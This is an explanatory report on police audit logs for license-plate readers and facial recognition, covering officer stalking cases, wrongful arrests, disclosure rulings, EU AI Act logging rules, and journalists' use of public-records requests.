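| Victim's search on Have I Been Flocked? | Stow, Massachusetts | For a former partner who said she had changed her identity to escape abuse | Unpaid leave and a criminal complaint |
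| Reporter who noticed patterns in public logs | Indian River County, Florida | Hundreds for a partner | Criminal charges |
| Reporter's inquiry | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands for an ex-fiancée over several years | The sheriff's office fired the deputy |
| Investigation of another officer | Milwaukee, Wisconsin | For two people over a year | Criminal charges |

The institute says that departments first discovered only a few of the stalking cases through internal investigations, and that most were discovered after victims reported the officer. This seems to conflict with WDRB's finding that agencies credited internal audits in most of the cases it reviewed. The findings differ partly because WDRB looked at misuse in general, while stalking victims often have reason to suspect something when the officer keeps turning up or mentions where they have been.

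The institute first published its analysis in April 2026, before a wave of audits that summer. An agency may also credit an audit with finding misuse when a complaint from outside the department or a reporter's question prompted the audit, which then confirmed the misuse.

The number of searches in some cases suggests that supervisors weren't looking at all. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer accused of running more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces charges over more than 6,000 searches. A department could find cases like these without advanced software by counting the searches for each plate and checking the highest totals. The Little Rock audit caught an officer after 28 searches.

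About a third of the institute's incidents come from Georgia, which has roughly 3% of the US population. This is better explained by Georgia agencies looking harder than by Georgia officers being more prone to misuse. The state has made misuse of plate readers a crime, and several of its agencies audited their logs in the summer of 2026. One finding can also lead to another. The Hall County sheriff's office dismissed two investigators in August, and three deputies resigned in September while under investigation in the same continuing audit (Maurer, 2026, *Hall County Flock audit exposes more unauthorized searches*; the institute's list). If other states audited as thoroughly, they would probably find many more cases.

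### What happened to the officers

Nearly all the officers on the institute's list of stalking cases lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. These outcomes may not be typical, because a department that quietly reprimands an officer creates no arrest record and the case may not make the news. Punishments on the wider list vary a lot. A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, received a two-day suspension for monitoring several people dozens of times, and a sergeant in Oklahoma City received a three-day suspension for months of personal searches.

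Sentences also vary. A California judge sent a former deputy to prison for six years, but his crimes included hiding a camera in a bathroom as part of a long campaign against his former fiancée. A Kansas lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife received 18 months of probation. A Florida officer who tracked a girlfriend received five years of probation and a $618 fine.

State law explains some of the differences. The Policing Project at New York University found that 13 states require police to audit plate-reader use, and at least eight have made misuse a crime. Idaho requires audits but has not made misuse a crime. Its audit law led to a report about the Jerome County sheriff to the state attorney general, who declined to charge him. The attorney general said that his office could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and that plate-reader misuse was not a "standalone crime" in Idaho.

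A log also doesn't protect a victim who can't get access to it in time. The Braselton chief's ex-girlfriend asked a judge for a restraining order in August 2025, but the judge refused because she had no evidence of current stalking. The logs that could have helped her became public later. State agents arrested the chief three months after her request, and he died before trial.

### Whether officers stop when they know someone is checking

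Langley argues for relying on audits partly because he thinks they deter misuse. He told the Post that Flock can make sure officers know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable." The best direct evidence for this idea comes from Jiang and colleagues (2022), who studied employees of a large academic medical center whom monitoring software had caught opening patients' records without authorization. About 2% of those who received a warning email soon afterward did it again, compared with about 40% of those who did not.

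The effect is very large for a measure that takes so little effort. Part of it may come from teaching people the rules, because an employee who opens a relative's record might not know this is forbidden. The email also showed each recipient that somebody had noticed a particular access, which a general warning in a training course doesn't do.

The trial has limits as evidence about police. It took place at one hospital, followed employees for a limited time, and tested whether people already caught would reoffend, not whether monitoring discouraged others from starting. It counted only the repeat offenses that the software detected, so an employee who learned to avoid detection would look like one who had stopped. A curious hospital worker is also easier to deter than an officer obsessed with a former partner.

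Some officers in the known cases kept searching when they had good reason to stop. After a prosecutor complained about the Jerome County sheriff, he searched for his wife's car several times a day over the following weeks, his successor told the Post. In Shively, Kentucky, an officer allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times even though she had an order of protection against him. Revoking access is likely to work better than a warning for officers like these.

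Police could still adapt the hospital's method for less serious cases. When a search matches no case, call or shift, the software could message the officer the same day to request an explanation. Many officers would reply with a case code they had forgotten to enter, which would reduce the reviewer's workload. But a message would alert an officer who was stalking someone, and that officer could then switch to a colleague's account or another database. The software should therefore send flags that suggest stalking only to an investigator.

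Some agencies now let fewer people search. After the arrests in Bibb County, the sheriff reduced the number of deputies with access to Flock (Sheffield, 2026, *Bibb sheriff reducing number of deputies with Flock access*). Milwaukee's police revoked access for most officers. This leaves fewer entries to review and fewer people able to misuse the system, but officers without access have to wait for a colleague to run a search. It also encourages officers to run searches as favors. One of the three Hall County deputies who resigned had run 10 unauthorized searches for a co-worker who had no access.

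## Facial recognition records in criminal cases

An officer's name, the time and the license plate searched can be enough to expose a stalker. When a facial recognition search leads to an arrest, a court also has to ask whether the search identified the right person. The software compares a probe image, the photograph that police submit, with a database of known faces and returns a candidate list, which ranks possible matches by likeness. If the log records only a detective's name, a time and the word "robbery", the court can't tell from it whether the photograph was sharp and produced one strong candidate or was blurred and produced 200 weak ones.

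Incorrect facial recognition results have contributed to at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States, according to a brief the ACLU and its allies filed in an Ohio murder case (*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

### From probe image to arrest

| Step | What police should keep | What a court can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a photograph | The original probe image and its source | Whether the face is clear and belongs to the culprit |
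| Preparing it | Every edited copy and a list of the edits | Whether editing changed the face |
| Running the search | The database, software version and threshold | Whether the culprit could have appeared, and how easily other people could |
| Receiving the results | The full candidate list with scores | Who else looked similar |
| Picking a candidate | The reviewer's name, choice and reasons | Whether the reviewer had grounds beyond the software's ranking |
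| Investigating | The evidence gathered afterwards and how police got it | Whether anything except likeness connects the suspect to the crime |

The source of a probe image matters because the image may not show the culprit. In 2017 New York police submitted a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because a man suspected of stealing beer looked like him, and they arrested someone from the search results. Probe images can also expose misuse, as they did in Evansville, where most of the images an officer submitted came from social media.

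A search can find only people whose photographs are in the database, so if the culprit's isn't there, every candidate is wrong. The threshold is the minimum similarity score a photograph needs to appear on the candidate list. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in a New Jersey case, says that police may set the threshold low so that the list is always full.

The number of wrong candidates a search returns depends on the database size and the match threshold. If a database holds N photographs of people other than the culprit, and the software wrongly accepts a fraction f of them at the chosen threshold, the search will return about N × f wrong candidates. Clearview AI advertises more than 70 billion images. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 100 million, a search of 70 billion images would return about 700 wrong candidates, while a search of a million mugshots would usually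 return none. Real systems often cap the list, and errors depend on the photograph, but the same score is weaker evidence when it comes from a much larger database. One search by police in Middleburg Heights, Ohio, produced 284 leads, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*.

A person then picks from the list. Research cited by the ACLU found that people reviewing candidate lists make errors about half the time. That makes the rejected candidates important, but police don't always keep a record of them. In 2020 an analyst in Hennepin County, Minnesota, searched with a still of a man carrying a television out of a clinic and received 20 booking photos. She ruled out several people by eye and named Gerald Archambault as a possible lead. She did not save the results, so his lawyers could not check who else had been on the list. In 2024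 a judge excluded the facial recognition evidence, finding that neither the software nor the process of choosing a lead reliably produced accurate results. The prosecution continued because an independent tip had named Archambault.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours over an October 2018 watch theft he had not committed. In March 2019, the Michigan State Police had run a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, which returned an old driver's license photo of Williams as a lead. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video picked it out.

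The most important omission was a full account of the evidence gathered after the match. The police appeared to have both a match and a witness, but the witness had only compared the same video with another photograph. If the warrant application had explained this, a magistrate could have seen that only Williams's appearance connected him to the shop.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules for its police. They may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a result followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold the lineup. When they seek a warrant, they must disclose the search and its known weaknesses, such as a poor probe image. The department also agreed to audit all cases since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and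 to notify prosecutors if it found arrests without independent evidence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Auditing case files makes more sense here than auditing log entries, since the log would show the Williams search as authorized and related to a real theft. But the audit covers only cases with warrants, so it would miss people whom a search led officers to question or to arrest without a warrant. It also depends on old files, which detectives compiled before they had to record these details.

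The settlement binds only Detroit. In 2025 Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, went to jail because a facial recognition search had identified her as the thief in several North Dakota bank cases. She says she had never been to that state. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time.

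Courts may push other departments toward rules like Detroit's. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a Florence detective who had allegedly relied on a facial recognition match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the check. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective immunity for now. Under that ruling, a record of the evidence gathered after a match protects careful officers as well as suspects. The complaint says that Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads, so the written rule evidently did not prevent the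 arrest. Requiring officers to record corroborating evidence, and a supervisor to read it before an arrest, might have prevented it.

### What New Jersey prosecutors must hand over

New Jersey's courts have gone furthest in specifying which records a defendant can demand. Police there used facial recognition to identify Francisco Arteaga as their prime suspect in the 2019 armed robbery of a cell phone store. Arteaga lived in Queens, New York, and said he had never been to New Jersey. Police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024).

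In June 2023, a state appeals court in *State v. Arteaga* reversed a trial judge's refusal to order disclosure (Mawla, 2023). The court granted all 13 items Arteaga had requested, including the original and edited probe images, the ranked candidate list with scores, the software's error rates and source code, and the analyst's notes and training. These items cover most of the table above, though Arteaga did not specifically ask for the threshold.

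Three years later, the state's Supreme Court narrowed the rule in a murder case. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched nearby street video, identified one man as "Fat Daddy," and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the man's profile photo through facial recognition, which returned Tybear Miles and other possible matches. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend later recognized him in images from about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the shooter.

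Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court that defendants don't automatically get all 13 items. Prosecutors had to disclose two kinds of information to Miles:

- **The tools:** the software's name, maker and version, information about its performance, and information about the database and operator.
- **How police used them:** the original probe image, any edited copies and the photographs that matched.

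The court said such basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. It did not order the release of the source code, which a defendant can get only by showing a "particularized need." Miles's lawyer had admitted not knowing whether the code would help.

That limit is sensible for most cases. A defendant can learn from the candidate list, but not from the source code, that police ignored a closer match. But the code and training data may matter if the dispute is about the software's reliability. Arteaga's expert argued that nobody could replicate the result without information about the model and its training data.

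The harder problem in Miles's case was finding the records. Prosecutors had produced only four pages, apparently from two searches. Miles ranked eighth of ten in one search, while the top five results in the other were all photographs of him. He would have looked like a much stronger suspect if a detective had kept only the second list. The searches may have used different probe images, databases or settings, but it isn't clear which from the court's description of the four pages. The New Jersey State Police found no record of a request under Miles's name or the case number, and the public defender's office told the court that it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

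A right to disclosure is of little use if the state can't find its records of the search. The court left it to the trial judge to decide what should happen if prosecutors fail to produce them.

### The Cleveland murder case

In Cleveland the records existed, but a detective didn't tell the judge about them. City cameras filmed one man shooting another on a street on February 14, 2024. On February 20, detectives watching a live feed saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave the same area and go to a store. They sent stills from the store's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an office that helps local police with intelligence. The center ran the stills through Clearview AI.

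The search returned at least eight photographs, showing several different people, according to the ACLU. In its email, the center called one of these people, Qeyeon Tolbert, a "likely match." In the sworn application for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the center. He did not mention facial recognition or the other candidates. A judge signed the warrant that day, and officers found a handgun and a black Adidas tracksuit.

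The probe image came from the store video, not the video of the shooting, so the search could at most name the man in the store. The claim that he was also the shooter rested on the detectives' own comparison of the two videos. Tolbert's lawyers argued that the application did not make clear which video the identification came from.

In *State v. Tolbert*, the center's report carried a disclaimer, quoted by Calabrese (2025), saying that officers should treat results as leads and verify them independently, and that nobody should use them in "any court filing." It also told police not to share the information outside their agency, which would have made it hard for an officer who complied to be open with a judge.

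In January 2025 the trial judge compared the center to an anonymous informant and excluded everything found in the apartment. Prosecutors appealed, saying the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge," The Record reported.

The appeals court reversed the ruling that September, but it did not rule that the detective could leave the search out of the warrant application. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether the detective misled the court knowingly or recklessly, whether the application justified a warrant without the false part, or whether the detective had presented a significant inference as a fact. The trial court then excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed a second time. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU and its allies filed their brief supporting Tolbert.

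Prosecutors argue that the application was strong enough without the identification, because police had watched the suspect use a front door that led only to Tolbert's apartment. The ACLU replies that the application described a building with several apartments and did not mention that the door led to only one of them.

An application that disclosed the search might well have succeeded. The detective could have written that the software had returned several people, and that one of them looked like the man in the store and was on parole at the building the suspect had used. An address is much better corroboration than a second look at the face, although Tolbert disputes that a state record listed that apartment as his parole address. The detective left out the search and so put at risk evidence that he might have obtained lawfully.

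### The argument that a match is only a lead

Tolbert could challenge the search only because a prosecutor eventually disclosed it, and many defendants never learn that such a search took place. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported on records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. It found that authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants" that they had used facial recognition software. Officers often wrote in their reports that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or that a witness had made the identification.

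Police say that a facial recognition match is a lead, not evidence. Robert Swanson, the police chief in Middleburg Heights, told News 5 Cleveland that it is "just to give us direction." On this view, the prosecution depends on what officers find when they follow the lead. If they find the stolen goods in a suspect's garage, the jury can judge that evidence without knowing how police first identified the suspect.

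The prosecutors in Miles's case argued in their *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion* that facial recognition was "irrelevant" because the informant's tip would have led officers to Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend anyway. The state's police chiefs, in a brief by NJSACOP (2025), objected to disclosing source code for software that prosecutors would not use at trial and that had played only a "minimal role." The state attorney general conceded that police should disclose basic information about a search, such as the image submitted and the matches found.

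In *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender*, Lerer (2025) argued that a trial could not be fair without any information about the technology. Miles disputed that police would have reached him without the search. He also wanted to know about the other people on the list, since one of them might be guilty, and to show that officers had focused on him too early. The Supreme Court accepted that the records could help him make these arguments, even though prosecutors did not plan to mention the search at trial.

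A facial recognition lead can also make a later eyewitness identification less reliable. The software selects people who look like the person in the probe image, so an innocent candidate is likely to resemble the culprit. If police put that candidate in a lineup with five people chosen in the ordinary way, a witness is more likely than usual to pick the candidate by mistake. The identification then appears to confirm the match, although both may result from the same resemblance. This is why Detroit now requires independent evidence before a lineup.

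The defence has the better argument about basic records. The argument that a match is only a lead depends on the later evidence being independent, and the defence can't test that without knowing about the search. Police who have kept the images and the candidate list can hand them over with little effort. Their objection to disclosure is stronger for source code, which usually belongs to a private company.

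Disclosure also depends on someone on the prosecution's side knowing that a search took place. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, counted 975 searches that the Fusion Center ran in nearly six months for 158 police agencies, which officials refused to name. Cleveland's public safety director told News 5 Cleveland that the city wasn't using the technology, although its own detective had relied on it in the Tolbert case. A prosecutor who asked the city for its facial recognition log could have received a wrong answer given in good faith. The detective's case file should therefore include the entry number from the system that ran the search.

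### The EU's rules for biometric logs

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging rules for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Under Article 12(3), such a system must be able to log when each use started and ended, the database it checked, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14(5) normally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police.

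This minimum requires less than the disclosure New Jersey courts have ordered. It doesn't expressly include the candidate list, the scores, the threshold or edits to the probe image, and it covers input data only for searches that led to a match. If police tried four photographs of a suspect without success and then got a match with a fifth, a log could meet the minimum without containing the first four, although the failed searches might help the defence.

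Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply these systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the police and other bodies that use the systems. Six months may be too short for a criminal case. Robert Williams was arrested about ten months after the facial recognition search that produced his photo, so a log kept for only the minimum period would have been deleted before his arrest.

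Article 26(10) partly fills this gap for searches of recorded images. Police who use such a system to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a judge or an independent authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime, which would cover many searches like the one in the Williams case. But they must still document every use in the police file, make that documentation available to market surveillance and data protection authorities on request, and report their use to these authorities each year. The article doesn't give defendants a right to see the documentation, so their access depends mainly on each country's criminal procedure law.

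These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make older systems comply, unless a significant change to a system's design makes the rules apply sooner. In the meantime, the Law Enforcement Directive still requires European police to log their searches, but it does not specifically require them to keep the probe image or the candidate list.

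## How journalists and the public obtained the logs

Journalists and volunteers have obtained millions of entries from plate-reader audit logs, because Flock copies each nationwide search into the network audit logs of thousands of agencies. Defendants who ask for search records usually get only those from their own cases.

### One willing agency

On March 6, 2025, police in Dallas ran several searches with the reason "ICE+ERO." ERO is the branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement that handles deportations. According to *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler, 2025), the searches covered 77,771 cameras in 6,674 networks. Dallas police declined to comment, but the reporters had already found the entries in a log from Danville, Illinois, a small city more than 700 miles away.

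Refusals were so ineffective because there were enough networks that at least one agency was likely to release its log. If each of the 6,674 networks belonged to a separate agency, and each agency independently had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing its log, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.999^6,674, or about 99.9%.

Requesting the logs took little effort. In February 2025, somebody signing as "e" copied another person's request on MuckRock and sent it to the Danville police. MuckRock's *FOIA Request* (2025) shows that the requester asked for both of Flock's audit logs, using the definitions in the company's documentation, and that the police attached the files to their reply.

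404 Media's story used a Danville log that covered June 2024 to May 5, 2025. Researchers had obtained it through a records request and asked the reporters not to name them because they feared retaliation. They picked out the roughly 4,000 immigration-related searches that the story reported from millions of entries. *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE*, published by The Barbed Wire, drew on the outlet's own review of the same data.

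The reporters then asked police departments about particular searches. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said that one search marked "immigration" came from a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had helped Homeland Security agents find a member of a retail theft ring. The chief in Palos Heights, Illinois, did not know why one of his officers, on loan to a federal drug task force, had typed "immigration violation." The figure of 4,000 therefore includes some searches that had nothing to do with deportation. Still, several departments confirmed that they had run searches on behalf of federal agents, sometimes as an informal favor.

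Danville's police chief replied that the data did not show his officers searching on behalf of ICE. His reply did not address the searches of Danville's cameras by other agencies, which the log showed, and he did not answer follow-up questions about them. Some chiefs may not have known how widely they were sharing access to their cameras. In Mount Prospect, Illinois, the chief said he hadn't realized that his department had opted into the feature that let Texas officers search its cameras, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

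### What officials changed

On June 12, 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that 46 out-of-state agencies had searched Illinois data in violation of state law, NPR Illinois (2025) reported. His office told Flock to block them and asked the attorney general to look into possible criminal charges, according to Shaw Local (2025). Mount Prospect cut off every out-of-state agency, and the Daily Herald reported that neighboring Arlington Heights turned off data sharing altogether.

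Flock also stopped agencies in other states from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* links this to its own reporting and to new legislation. The release of the logs doesn't fully account for the change, because Virginia had just passed a law on plate readers, and Flock says it disabled nationwide searches for California agencies in March 2025, two months before the Danville story.

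That August, released logs from three police departments contradicted the company. They showed that US Customs and Border Protection regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments said it had not known it was sharing data with the agency. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) admitted that some of Flock's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" and that the company had run pilot programs with two federal agencies. He said Flock had learned the full facts from the same audit logs its customers use. Flock's leadership had been unaware of the border agency's pilot, according to the Illinois announcement carried in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*.

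### Flock removes names and plates

Until late 2025, an agency could see in its network audit log which officer elsewhere had searched for which car. Most agencies masked the plates before releasing the log. On December 9, a Flock executive told police customers that the company would take the details out itself. Colwell (2025), in *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, listed what would go and what would stay:

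| Removed from network audit logs | Kept or added |
|---|---|
| Officer's name | Name of the agency that searched |
| License plate | Date of the search |
| "Vehicle fingerprint," meaning details such as make, color or bumper stickers | Offense type, chosen from a menu |
| Typed reason | A unique identifier for the search |

Colwell said the planned date was January 31. One police agency, which van Pelt does not name, told a requester that Flock had already removed names, plates and vehicle details on December 11.

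Having thousands of copies protects against an agency that refuses to release its own log, but not against a supplier that edits every copy. The 99.9% calculation holds only if agencies decide independently. When one company decides for all of them, a requester can ask every agency in the country and still not find a plate.

The reduced logs still show what agencies do. In January 2026, officers of the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission searched more than 5,000 networks at a time under offense types such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.," according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The offense menu may have helped outsiders see what these searches were for.

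Private misuse is now much harder to detect. If a log contains 400 searches by one agency, an outsider can't tell whether they concern 400 cars or one. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* argues that the change prevents stalking victims and other police departments from noticing suspicious patterns. The new search identifier could help if it also appears in the searching agency's own log, because a requester could then ask for the full entry by number. But the searching agency, which has the most reason to refuse, would have to agree to release it.

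### Refusals, fees and exemptions

In a September 2025 guide to answering requests, quoted by Have I Been Flocked?, Flock told agencies to consider redacting plates, search reasons and case numbers, negotiating a shorter period, and charging a fee in advance. Critics at Have I Been Flocked? complain that Flock says only its customers can disclose the data, while customers say only Flock has it. The guide weakens the customers' excuse, because it explains that they can download their logs as spreadsheets, 31 days at a time.

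Agencies demand vastly different fees for similar records requests. North Richland Hills, a suburb of Fort Worth, Texas, demanded $2.3 million in advance from an activist who uses the name Phil Mynona. A city spokesperson confirmed the invoice to Runnels (2026), who reported it in *Texas Flock records are harder to get and more expensive*. Mynona had asked for communications about errors and misuse rather than for search logs, and the city proposed to search about a terabyte of them at $15 an hour. At that rate, $2.3 million would pay one full-time employee for more than 70 years. Mynona had sent nearly identical requests to almost 200 agencies. The city of Sealy gave him more than 400,000 pages for free, and the highest price he remembered from any other agency was $5,000.

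A broad request for emails takes more work than exporting a spreadsheet, so some of these charges may reflect real costs, but that can't explain every difference. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Records Cost $2.3 Million in a Texas City* (2026) repeats a report that Irving, near Dallas, asked for $70,000 for records that neighboring Carrollton had provided for free.

Agencies can also rely on exemptions that predate the technology. Fort Collins Police Services in Colorado says that any release of Flock audit data requires a five-factor analysis under *Harris v. Denver Post*, a 2005 state Supreme Court decision. The test weighs privacy, confidentiality and continuing investigations against the public purpose of a release. The test is reasonable for a single case file but much harder to apply to a log with millions of entries, each about a different investigation. An official who weighs the log as a whole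 could withhold all of it because some entries are sensitive.

### Facial recognition leaves no copies elsewhere

Journalists have had much less success obtaining facial recognition logs. For *Facial recognition audit logs/usage statistics*, Feathers sent requests through MuckRock to police and sheriff's departments across the country. Of 30 requests, 17 ended with "no responsive documents," including those to Los Angeles, Houston, Seattle and New Orleans. MuckRock marks only five as completed. Detroit's police asked for payment, and the rest were unanswered, withdrawn or in need of correction.

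A reply of "no responsive documents" can mean that a department doesn't use facial recognition, that it uses the software but keeps no log, or that another body runs its searches. Cleveland's detective, for example, obtained results through a regional center, so the city may have had no log to release. A requester could check a denial about plate readers against other agencies' logs. A facial recognition search leaves no record in other agencies' logs, because the software compares a photograph with one database and doesn't notify the agencies whose photographs are in it.

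### The harm from unredacted logs

Flock had a serious reason to change its logs, because at least four police departments had released them without redacting anything, as 404 Media reported in *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. One file held more than 700,000 searches from June 2025, with officers' names, license plates and reasons such as "homicide" or "drug trafficking." Have I Been Flocked? is a search tool built from released logs. By its own count, it covers more than 2.3 million plates.

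Some of those plates belong to crime victims, and others probably belong to witnesses. Anyone can look up a neighbor's plate and may find it labeled "fugitive," though the neighbor may only have lent someone the car. Suspects can check whether the police are looking for them. EFF and 404 Media had both held unredacted logs for some time but chose not to publish them, to avoid exposing the people police had searched for.

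Logs can expose personal details even when the plate is masked, because officers paste those details into other fields. In *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, van Pelt describes a Houston entry that masked only the plate and gave a person's name, birth date, phone number and criminal history. Another leak included a 157-page report on an active gang murder investigation. Redaction can also fail. A resident of Alameda, California, writing on longform.social, found that readers could copy officers' names and searches out of an audit memo that the police thought they had redacted.

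With so many copies, these mistakes are more likely to matter. If one in 1,000 agencies forgets to redact, a search that covers 6,674 networks will leak from about seven of them. Even a department that redacts its own logs can't stop an agency in another state from exposing its investigation.

The evidence of danger to officers is weaker. Flock told 404 Media that the website was "doxxing cops during active investigations," and a firm working for Flock asked two of the site's hosting companies to take it down. One, Cloudflare, found "insufficient evidence of a violation." A Houston-area police intelligence center also warned that people might use the site to retaliate against officers, but gave no evidence, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague as Permissible*.

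Langley of Flock wrote to Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, that activists were turning public records into "a weapon against you and against us." Williams replied that residents were asking legitimate questions and called this "democracy in action." The city canceled its Flock contract days later.

Flock removed the sensitive fields from the logs police receive as well as from files meant for the public, so a chief can no longer see which officer from another town searched the chief's cameras. It could have masked the fields only in the public files. Removing them from police logs keeps thousands of agencies from receiving each other's targets, which a corrupt officer could use to warn a friend. Flock could also have dealt with that risk by limiting the full log to a few auditors at each agency. Van Pelt also points out that a length limit on the text box would have kept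 officers from pasting in whole reports.

### Delays, codes and totals

One way to make a log useful to outsiders without exposing every plate is to release entries late. With a one-year delay, most suspects would learn nothing useful about a live investigation. But the Danville log ended only three weeks before 404 Media's story, so that delay would have let the searches done for ICE continue unnoticed until 2026. A one-year delay could also protect officers from discipline, since at least one department's union contract allows only 90 days for an internal investigation. Victims and witnesses would gain little, because their plates would still identify them a year later.

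An agency can also replace each officer's name and each plate with a code that stays the same from entry to entry. A reader could then see, for example, that officer 4182 had searched for car 90317 about 400 times, mostly at night, and ask the agency to investigate, without learning who the officer or the car's owner was.

The codes should be random, or depend on a secret key that an independent body holds. If software computed them from the plates by a public formula, anyone could reverse them by trying every plate. There are 36^7, or about 78 billion, combinations of seven letters and digits, which a modern graphics card could try in minutes. Even with random or keyed codes, someone who saw an officer stop a car at a particular time might find that search in the log and follow the officer's and the car's codes through every other entry. Changing the codes each year would limit this tracking,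 but would also hide misuse that continued from one year to the next.

Published totals are the safest option. In July 2026, police in Columbus, Ohio, announced that an audit had found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches among almost 20 million in the city's Flock data, and that a Columbus officer had run only one of them, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). The police said they were working to restrict access for outside agencies. Residents could see from these totals that outside agencies had run the other searches, but they had to trust the police to count correctly.

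Search totals are also easy to misread. In Dunwoody, Georgia, a resident who obtained the city's records found that 87 agencies had searched its cameras more often than its own police. WSB-TV's *17 million searches of Flock cameras in one metro city* (2026) reported that Houston's police led with 961,395 searches. Dunwoody's police explained that these agencies were searching the whole country for particular plates, so Houston's total reflects its size and its habit of searching nationwide rather than an interest in Dunwoody.

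| What the agency releases | Can outsiders see searches for immigration enforcement? | Can they see one officer tracking one car? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Yes, if officers state the purpose | Yes | Anyone can look up anyone's plate |
| Entries without names or plates | Yes, if officers state the purpose | No | Typed text may still identify people |
| Entries with consistent codes | Yes, if officers state the purpose | Yes | Identifying one search can reveal others |
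| Totals | Only if the agency counts them | No | Outsiders can't check the count |

Consistent codes with a short delay are the best of these options for finding misuse by individuals. Agencies would still have to remove typed text that identifies people, and an independent reviewer would have to check the full entries when a pattern looked suspicious.

### Flock's transparency portals

The public search file on an agency's Flock transparency portal used to give each officer a permanent code. Have I Been Flocked? worked out which codes belonged to which officers, and the codes then disappeared. According to van Pelt, the files now show "redacted" in their place, so a reader can no longer tell whether one officer ran 400 searches or 400 officers ran one each.

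In August 2026, Langley wrote that more than 1,500 agencies had published a portal, and urged the others to do the same. More than 6,000 agencies belong to the nationwide sharing network, so most probably don't have one. A portal shows the agency's policy, how long it keeps data, which agencies it shares with, and some of its search activity. Residents can use it to learn the rules, and someone in a town like Mount Prospect could spot an out-of-state sharing partner that the police chief had overlooked.

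Portals are much less useful for learning whether officers follow those rules. For example, the search file omits license plates. Flock also keeps an event log, which records changes such as a plate added to a watchlist or a new sharing arrangement. According to Have I Been Flocked?, residents generally have to request this log separately, along with screenshots of the system's settings. Without it, they can see only an agency's current sharing arrangements.

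### Estonia's data tracker

In Estonia, people can log in to the state portal and use the data tracker to see who opened their records in government databases and when, according to Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. Anyone who finds an unexplained entry can complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. Because people see only searches of their own data, the tracker avoids the main harm of Have I Been Flocked?, where anyone can look up anyone else's plate.

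According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, the authority supplies a technical standard, but the tracker covers a database only after its owner builds the connection to X-Road, the system through which Estonian public bodies exchange data. A citizen who sees no entries therefore can't conclude that nobody looked at their data. Police searches are harder to disclose, because an immediate notice of every search would tell suspects that the police were interested in them. Article 15 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive allows countries to restrict people's access to police data about them where that access could obstruct an investigation.

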